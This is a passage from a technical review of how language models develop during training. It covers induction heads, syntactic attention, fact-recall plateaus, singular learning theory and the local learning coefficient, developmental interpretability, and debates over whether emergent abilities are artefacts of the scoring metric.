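Two things that happen in the same window need not be cause and effect. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could find the token after B without help from a previous-token head. In this "smeared key" design, the key at position j becomes

s × (key at position j) + (1 − s) × (key at position j − 1),

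where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns for itself. When s is close to 0, position 3 in the example above has the key of the B before it, and a single layer is enough for induction.

One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models with smeared keys acquired it earlier than usual. This is causal evidence because making induction heads easier to form changed whether and when in-context learning appeared. However, smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that relies on the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

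The researchers also switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They did not run this test on the large models, where other kinds of heads that work in combination may form at the same time and contribute as much. The evidence for those models is mainly correlations and examples. For example, one head in a 40-layer model passed the random-token test and also helped translate between English, French and German.

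### Why induction heads appear suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the cause of the sudden rise in a two-layer model small enough to manipulate throughout training. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model could find the answer only in the input. It soon learned to choose one of the two labels shown, but its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

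All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached about 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the other seven together did the same without it. Researchers who switched off one head at a time would therefore have concluded that hardly any mattered. The number of heads does not explain the sudden rise, because a model trained with just one working head in the second layer also had a sudden drop in loss, only slightly later.

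Singh and colleagues traced the drop to three interdependent parts of the circuit. One copies information about each token to the next position, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. To study them separately, the researchers fixed the activations of some parts at their correct values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly from the beginning when the model had to learn only the final copying step, but the plateau and sudden drop returned when it had to learn two or more parts together.

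A toy model with three numbers, a, b and c, shows why. Suppose that training has to bring their product to 1. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

with matching equations for b and c. If b and c are already 1 and a starts at 0.01, the product reaches one half after 0.7 time units. If only c is already 1 and the other two start at 0.01, it takes 4.6 units. If all three start at 0.01, it takes about 99. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, for the same reason that deep linear networks plateau.

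Each of the three parts evolves smoothly, as Singh and colleagues describe, only if it learns while the other two already work. When all three numbers in the toy model start small, each is only about 0.02 after 50 time units and 0.1 after 90, and then all three rise sharply together. Anyone tracking one part of the circuit in an ordinary run would therefore probably see a sudden rise too. Lavie and colleagues' theory, in which a previous-token head appears abruptly as the amount of data grows, covers only one of the three parts.

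The training data affect when the drop happens. More character types slowed the matching step, more labels slowed the copying step, and either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a small model whose training can be described with 19 numbers. Only three of them grew large, and the loss fell as they grew. Together, these three form an induction head. Training only these three produced almost the same loss curve, but the loss fell slightly faster.

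In-context learning may not last. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study, by several of the same researchers, in which the ability faded with long enough training.

### Syntactic attention and grammar

With induction heads, the internal change and the new ability arrive together. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change that comes slightly before the ability it seems to support. They trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that learns to fill in hidden words, three times from different random starting weights. Like Catteau and colleagues in their experiment on dataset size, they measured how often the word that a given word attended to most was its grammatical parent, but they tracked this over the course of each run.

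To test grammar, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5.

The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score spiked at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise rapidly later, before the drop ended, so the internal change came first by at most about 10,000 steps.

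Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding where its curve accelerated most. Even a very smooth curve has such a point, so this method can establish the order of the changes but not whether they were sudden. Almost all of the rise in the attention score came in one brief window in each of the three runs, which is better evidence of suddenness.

They then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps were:

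| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the attention pattern throughout training also removed the sudden rise in grammar scores. This is stronger evidence than switching off attention heads in a finished model, because a finished model may rely on a structure it could have learned to do without.

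Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. When a penalty suppressed this attention, the model still kept about 70 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting hidden words in general, so some of the lost grammar may be a side effect. Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve grammar. Across ordinary runs with different starting weights, models with more syntactic attention were not more capable. The attention score is therefore a better sign of when grammar is about to improve than of how good it will become.

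Briefly suppressing syntactic attention gave a slightly lower loss, though the advantage faded in longer runs. With the pattern suppressed, the model developed a different strategy at around step 6,000. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before that point, syntactic attention still appeared, sometimes earlier than usual, but when they lifted it well after, the spike never came. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models. This suggests that changing the training settings during an internal transition can do lasting damage.

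### Recall circuits that form during a plateau

When a model learns facts, the internal change can be much more gradual. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights, not counting its token vectors, on artificial biographies. Each invented person has six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The test biographies describe the same people in new sentences, so the model has to know the facts, not just the wording.

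We can calculate exactly the minimum loss for a model that knows how common each birthplace is but nothing about individuals. The transformer quickly reached this loss and stayed there until it began to recall facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the dataset.

Recall was flat during the plateau, but throughout it the model put a growing share of its attention on the person's name when predicting an attribute. During training, error signals travel backwards through the attention pattern, so while little of the model's attention is on the name, only a weak signal reaches the layers that could store facts about that person.

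Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training new models with attention patterns from different checkpoints of an earlier model. Patterns from later in the plateau sped up learning, and patterns from after the plateau removed it altogether. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage attention goes mostly to the words that indicate which attribute comes next. Gopalani and Hu's experiments on algorithmic tasks gave a similar result, so slow learning of attention seems to be a common cause of plateaus.

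The plateau was longer when the training data included more people, possibly because a model has to process several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the person's attributes stay the same. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Learning to recall facts about the people who appear often probably builds a circuit that then works for the rest.

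When the plateau ended, recall rose gradually, so the abrupt change was in the rate of improvement more than in the level of recall. As soon as the model started to recall real facts, it also began to make confident, incorrect predictions about people who were not in its training data, which shows that an unwanted behaviour can appear at the same time as a useful ability.

### The geometry of the whole representation

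Each of these studies began with a particular circuit or type of attention. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, instead measured how many directions a model's activations occupy. They used the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. Like Kazanskii's effective dimension, it is low when a few directions dominate. If one of ten directions has 90 per cent of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective rank is only about 1.7.

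Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the final-layer activations at the last token of each text, using checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The effective rank collapsed quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. The larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of a further expansion and compression late in training. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

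Only the initial collapse in this sequence is clearly fast. It happens while developers are gradually raising the learning rate, so it may be a response to the training schedule. The later switch from expansion to compression happens slowly.

Li and colleagues compared these phases with behaviour in Pythia models of at least 1 billion weights. During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly resembled those of a simple statistical model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training text, and this resemblance peaked near the end of the phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose steadily through both later phases. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, rose suddenly at about the time the resemblance peaked, and most of the gain came during compression.

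Li and colleagues call these findings primarily correlational, and two of their other results suggest that compression may not produce the new ability. They reproduced the same three phases in a toy linear model just by making some words much more common than others and giving the model fewer dimensions than words. Almost every language model meets these conditions, whatever abilities it acquires. They also removed the ten directions with the most variance from fully trained models. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, SciQ accuracy barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.849, whereas keeping only those ten directions reduced it to 0.225. Compression concentrates variance in the leading directions, yet these directions seem to matter little for this test. They might matter more for TriviaQA, which the experiment did not cover.

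Effective rank also can't show which features have appeared. Researchers can identify them with a crosscoder, a small network that reconstructs the activations of several checkpoints from one shared list of features. A feature's strength at each checkpoint shows when it formed and whether it later faded.

A smooth loss curve can also hide changes in a model's output. In Hong and Hong's Shakespeare model, the shift in the generated text centred on steps 230 to 250, and the average length of correctly formed words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of non-words peaked around step 250 and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong interpret this brief worsening as the model crossing a barrier, as in a first-order transition. A simpler explanation is that the model had just begun to write longer strings, which can be misspelled in more ways.

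### Sorting the cases

These changes differ in where the suddenness lies:

| Internal change | Models | How fast it was | What happened to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 2 layers to 13 billion weights | Sudden | In-context learning rose in the same window |
| Syntactic attention | BERT-Base | Sudden | Grammar scores rose quickly, shortly afterwards |
| Attention to names | 44 million weights | Gradual | Recall stayed flat, then began to climb |
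| Grouping of name tokens | 44 million weights | Sudden | Recall stayed flat |
| Collapse of effective rank | 160 million to 12 billion weights | Fast | Loss fell smoothly, and early output was repetitive |
| Switch from expansion to compression | 160 million to 12 billion weights | Gradual | TriviaQA scores rose suddenly, SciQ scores steadily |

Induction heads and syntactic attention are the clearest cases in which a model's internal structure and behavior both changed suddenly. Only syntactic attention would have given any warning, because it appeared before the related ability, though only slightly before.

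Fact recall is the best example of gradual internal change with a more sudden change in behavior, although recall then takes time to build up. The switch from expansion to compression is a weaker example because nobody has shown that it contributes to the rise in TriviaQA scores.

Language models learn to group name tokens suddenly, but this internal change has little visible effect. Before a model can look up a person, an early attention layer has to combine the parts of the name. Zucchet and colleagues found that the circuit for this formed within a few hundred steps, but recall did not improve until the later circuit had formed. They suggest that the early circuit forms quickly because it also helps the model predict which sentence comes next, so its effect may appear in a part of the loss they were not tracking.

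Internal reorganisations that have no obvious effect at the time are probably more common than the published cases suggest. Researchers usually notice a jump in behaviour or in the loss first and then look inside the model for its cause, so they would miss these changes.

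## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

To find internal changes that have no obvious effect on behaviour, researchers need a measurement they can use without knowing which circuit to look for. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a network's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory also predicts sudden switches between solutions as the amount of data grows.

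### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that it has a single best setting of its parameters and that any small move away from this setting changes the predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. In a two-layer linear network, doubling a mode's weight into the hidden layer and halving its weight out leaves the output unchanged, so the best settings form a curve. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Models like these are called singular.

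The learning coefficient, λ, measures the slack. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region falls roughly as ε^λ. Here are three cases with two weights, u and v, and a minimum at zero:

| Loss above the minimum | Low-loss region | λ | Shrinkage when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc | 1 | 100-fold |
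| (u + v)² | Strip | ½ | 10-fold |
| u⁴ | Strip that narrows slowly | ¼ | About 3-fold |

In a regular model with d weights, λ is always d/2, but in a singular model it is lower and can differ between solutions. The local learning coefficient is the value of λ around one particular solution. A low value means that many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, so the solution is simple in the sense that it takes little information to specify.

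### How more data favours a more complex solution

In Bayesian learning, the free energy of a group of similar solutions is minus the logarithm of their total probability, leaving out a constant that all groups share. For n examples, Watanabe's formula gives

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss per example at the best solution in the group. The probability of a weight setting falls exponentially with n times its loss, so most of the group's probability belongs to settings within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of that region is about (1/n)^λ. Multiplying it by e^(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula, apart from smaller terms.

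The group with the lowest free energy has most of the probability. As n grows, nL grows faster than λ ln n, so a complex solution with a lower loss eventually becomes more probable than a simpler one. This cannot happen in a regular model, because all its solutions have the same λ.

Chen and colleagues worked this out for their toy model of superposition, in which a network represents six features as arrows in a plane. The network has 18 adjustable numbers, which are two coordinates for each arrow and a constant, called a bias, for each feature. The hexagon solution fixes everything except its overall rotation. That leaves 17 constrained directions, each contributing ½ to λ, so λ is 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the sixth feature's two coordinates and bias free to vary within limits, so its λ is 7.

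The hexagon's loss is 0.04819 and the pentagon's is 0.06874. Over n examples, the hexagon's lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.02055n relative to the pentagon's, but its greater complexity adds 1.5 ln n. These two amounts are equal at about 445 examples. The hexagon also has larger weights, which have low probability under the Bayesian prior. This adds about 2.75 to its free energy and moves the point of equal free energy to 601 examples. With this term included, the odds are about 34 to 1 in favour of the pentagon at 400 examples and about 39 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at 800.

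Chen and colleagues then drew weight settings at random according to their Bayesian probability, using ten datasets of each size. The switch from pentagons to hexagons came between 600 and 700 examples. The agreement is impressive, given that the formula is exact only in the limit of large n. Below 400 examples they had trouble classifying the samples, so those results do not test the theory.

### Training takes a different route

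Chen and colleagues also trained the network in the ordinary way on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a four-arrow solution to make transitions easier to see. The loss plateaued at levels that matched the losses of known solutions, and the estimated λ jumped each time the loss dropped. They call this pattern "opposing staircases".

Training runs that reached the pentagon never went on to the hexagon, even though the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier may separate the two, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any one step. Algorithms also got stuck in old solutions in the committee machine.

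The match was better in the other direction. They observed eight kinds of transition during training and calculated whether each had a Bayesian counterpart, meaning a number of examples at which the posterior shifts between the same two solutions. Six appeared to have one, and the other two were inconclusive. But this test is easy to pass, because if the loss falls and λ rises, the two free energies must cross at some number of examples unless the smaller terms prevent it. The result therefore shows little more than that training moved from simple solutions to complex ones.

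*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Estimating the coefficient

In a large network nobody can count the constrained directions by hand. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that exact values generally require a separate mathematical analysis for each model. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, one takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights close to where they started. The estimate is

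nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint),

where β sets how strongly the loss holds the weights back. If there is a lot of slack, the weights can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. When the low-loss volume grows as ε^λ, the average rise in loss is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

This derivation assumes the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is rarely true in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true local learning coefficients of transformers, so the estimates can't be checked directly. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trust the ranking of their estimates but not the absolute values.

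In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked estimates of λ indirectly. A solution with more slack should survive coarser rounding of its weights, so they rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the precision the models needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both quantities increase during training, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. The linear relationship is better evidence than correlation alone, though the fit excludes some checkpoints.

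A more serious problem is that sampling can move the weights too far from the checkpoint. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings moved each weight in a Pythia model by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Those samples no longer describe the area around the checkpoint. When the researchers made the pull toward the checkpoint strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended almost entirely on that pull and very little on the loss.

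### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two models and divided each run into stages wherever the λ curve briefly flattened. One model was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The changes in loss and λ below come from an earlier version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024).

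| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases, using word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

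The other model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned the best prediction that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones as many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

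Eight of the ten stages had a counterpart in structure or behaviour. The evidence for a change in behaviour is weakest in the language model's third stage, where the main change was in attention patterns. An early sign of the induction circuit appeared during the second stage, when the heads that would later form it began to read from and write to the same directions, before their attention patterns or the model's output changed measurably.

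The count overstates the evidence that these stages are real. The stages cover the whole run, so any change must fall in one, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. They report only that the stages "roughly coincided" with the changes. However, runs with different starting weights gave similar stages, and for the regression model, simpler measures of the loss's curvature did not show the boundaries clearly.

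Most of the stages are not sudden, either. The stage in which induction heads form takes up 17 per cent of the language model's training run. The earlier version of the paper described in-context learning as emerging in "discrete developmental stages". The later version describes distinct periods of change, and adds that changes in larger models are expected to be more gradual.

In three of the ten stages, the estimated λ fell while the model kept improving. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Bayesian transition underlies each change. Ignoring smaller terms, a solution that is both simpler and more accurate has lower free energy at every amount of data, so there is no threshold at which it becomes the preferred solution. Hoogland and colleagues describe explaining these stages as an open problem.

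The simpler pattern, in which λ rises as performance improves, also appears in reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended Watanabe's formula to this kind of training and tested it on an agent that looks for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, then went deliberately to the top-left region, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward dropped sharply and the estimated λ jumped.

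### From whole models to single heads

A single local learning coefficient for the whole model cannot show where a change happened. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the coefficient while varying only one attention head's weights and holding the rest fixed. They used the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues.

The heads' curves were similar early in training and then gradually diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the functions that Wang and colleagues had separately identified for the heads. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction heads, had low values, and heads that memorise many phrases had high ones.

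They also measured the loss on particular kinds of text. Two induction heads had almost the same λ on general text, but one had a much higher λ on code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common there. As expected, switching it off mostly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters. The method also led them to a group of first-layer heads that initially memorised simple phrases and later in training began to support second-layer heads, including one that matches nested brackets.

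Ji and colleagues tested the approach on a much larger model, Pythia-1B, at all 154 of its public checkpoints. Using only interventions such as switching components off, they identified 26 of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers as a circuit for matching brackets. For every component, they then tracked how much the model's predictions changed without it and how steeply the loss rose when its weights shifted slightly. Changes in these two measures from one checkpoint to the next had a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's effect on predictions with the median for the whole model. The steepness therefore mostly followed a trend that all the components shared.

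A measure closer to λ, which counts the constrained directions, was more specific to each component. Yet within the circuit it barely tracked changes in importance (a correlation of 0.09), because the circuit grew stronger along directions that the loss already constrained. This is discouraging for monitoring, since a circuit could become much more influential while the count hardly changed. The result comes from one model that learned one artificial task gradually and only in part, so it does not show how the count would behave during a sudden change.

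### Developmental interpretability and its premise

These studies of training stages and attention heads belong to a research programme called developmental interpretability. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed understanding a network by following how its structure forms, one phase transition at a time, much as biologists study an animal by following the embryo. For AI safety, the aim is to detect when a structural change happens and which weights it involves, so that researchers know when and where to apply other tools. Ideally, developers could then prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or stop the training run.

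The programme's working hypothesis is that enough of what a network learns, though not necessarily all of it, appears in transitions to make them a useful way to organise interpretability. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists four ways this could fail. Transitions might account for only a few structures, such as induction heads, while almost everything else forms gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody can pick out the important ones. Each might involve most of the network. Finally, understanding the resulting structures might not be enough to understand the whole network.

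It also conjectures that most of the sudden changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. Critics object that an S-shaped loss curve does not establish this. Interdependent parts of a circuit can produce such a curve, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments on induction heads, without two competing minima of a free energy.

Defenders of the programme reply that the objection conflates dynamical and Bayesian transitions. A dynamical transition requires only that training stays near one critical point of the loss (where the gradient is zero) and then moves to another, and interdependent parts can produce this. Researchers can separately investigate whether a Bayesian transition underlies it by checking whether λ is higher afterwards. The defenders conceded in 2023 that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy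 models, though they were fairly confident that such transitions exist.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. Estimates of λ in larger networks are uncertain, and for the reasons given above, a higher λ after a drop in loss is weak evidence. Even a proven Bayesian transition might not explain the timing of the change, which can depend on the starting weights. The programme could continue without the conjecture, since a measure that reliably detects structural change would be useful whatever causes the change.

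The safety aims of this work depend on detecting changes during training, but so far detection has been mostly retrospective. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the completed curve and looked for flat stretches, which are hard to recognise until the curve starts moving again. Wang and colleagues grouped heads by their curves over the whole run. Chen and colleagues could identify the plateaus in their toy model because they had already worked out the possible solutions mathematically. Estimating λ requires only a checkpoint and some data, so a developer could do it during a run, but would still have to work out what had changed.

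## How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

A change in a model's behaviour can look sudden or gradual depending on how researchers score the behaviour. The best-known dispute about this concerns models of different sizes, but the same problem arises with checkpoints from a single training run.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Such abilities were hard to foresee. When GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings, its developers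 suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion weights, later did better than chance on the same test.

### Twenty correct tokens in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match accuracy gives credit only if every token of an answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

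| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

If answers are 20 tokens long and token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent lifts exact-match accuracy from about 1 to 36 per cent, while the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily from 4 to 1. A small test set makes the rise look even sharper. At 70 per cent per-token accuracy, the model would usually get all 200 questions on a test wrong, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely.

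Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. But they had only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so these results cannot rule out a jump between those two sizes.

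Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 per cent goes from being marked wrong to being marked right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice scoring. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained image-compression networks whose average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" appeared suddenly.

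Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict the size at which scores would rise.

A strict metric can still be the right one. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a sudden rise in working programs matters even if the underlying progress is gradual. A more lenient metric may not track the ability we care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a task of unscrambling words, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer was only weakly related to exact-match accuracy. A smooth curve on that metric is therefore of little use for predicting when a model will start finding the right words.

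### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted task performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 tasks. Checkpoints with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of model size.

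On eight tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also used a continuous metric, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found that thresholds on MMLU and a test of common sense remained when they measured probabilities instead.

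Du and colleagues' results also cast doubt on one of the continuous metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one random option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model that is only guessing can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues found that scores on the exams got better than 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold.

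They found a kink followed by a gradual climb, not a jump. Their checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, so the kink could also be a quick but smooth bend. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. Still, most of the evidence comes from successive checkpoints of the same runs, so it is more direct evidence about change during training than a comparison of finished models would be.

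### When an average hides runs that jump

Most plots of ability against size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

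As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one model per size could have seen either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on the random seeds.

Suppose that 40 per cent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 per cent at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 36 per cent chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like an emergent ability, and a 16 per cent chance of the reverse. The average score over many runs would rise smoothly from 40 to 60 per cent of full marks, though hardly any single model would score in that range.

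The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous metric, so it was not an artefact of exact match. They did find one abrupt change with size. No model succeeded until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and then a successful group appeared at once. This happened at a smaller size than most runs needed to succeed, so the threshold would have appeared too high on the usual plot.

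Zhao and colleagues also looked for the split in larger models. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they randomly reset the last attention layer and output weights of Qwen2.5 models, then continued training them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models formed two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the groups differ mainly in whether they learned the format, and resetting a layer is a poor substitute for a fresh pretraining run.

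### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss curve

Averaging over examples can hide jumps in the same way as averaging over runs. If a model learns a thousand small skills, each abruptly but at a different time, its overall loss falls smoothly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills without deciding in advance what they were. Plotting the loss separately for each example helps, but one example can depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, therefore also divides each example's change in loss among directions in which the weights move. Between two checkpoints, the share that belongs to one direction is roughly

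(slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it),

plus a correction for curvature. If the weights move 0.1 along a direction where the slope is −3, and 0.1 along another where it is +2, the first contributes −0.3 and the second +0.2. The total loss falls by only 0.1, which hides most of what happened.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints, and discarded any along which the average loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they added up each example's changes in loss over time and grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

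The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as hundreds or thousands, but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. Those digits made up at most 51 per cent of any group. When the digits were grouped using POLCA, 97 per cent of those in one group required a carry. In 36 per cent of POLCA's groups, learning accelerated most after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves showed this late acceleration.

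In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, many groups of examples matched grammatical constructions. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss moved one way for phrases that rename a noun and the opposite way for similar-looking items in a list. The curves for some groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss curves for the same examples stayed smooth.

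The numbers are less convincing than the individual curves. POLCA produces groups for every direction, so its best group has more chances to be pure. The 36 per cent figure relies on the same kind of dating that Chen and colleagues used for syntactic attention, which can show that learning came late but not that it was abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues also removed examples whose loss rose along a given direction before grouping the rest. In the addition task, this removed nearly half of the examples on average. A breakthrough along one direction may therefore bring little overall improvement, even on the examples it helps.

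POLCA would be hard to use on a large model. It needs the directions of steepest curvature, which take a lot of computation to find, and in the addition task it used measurements every 20 steps.

### Internal geometry in small and large models

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem of scoring by comparing the activations of small and large models. In *The Geometry of Thought* (January 2026), Anderson compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, counting how many directions cover 95 per cent of the variance in the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes out its reasoning. For legal questions the count fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For science it hardly changed (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both.

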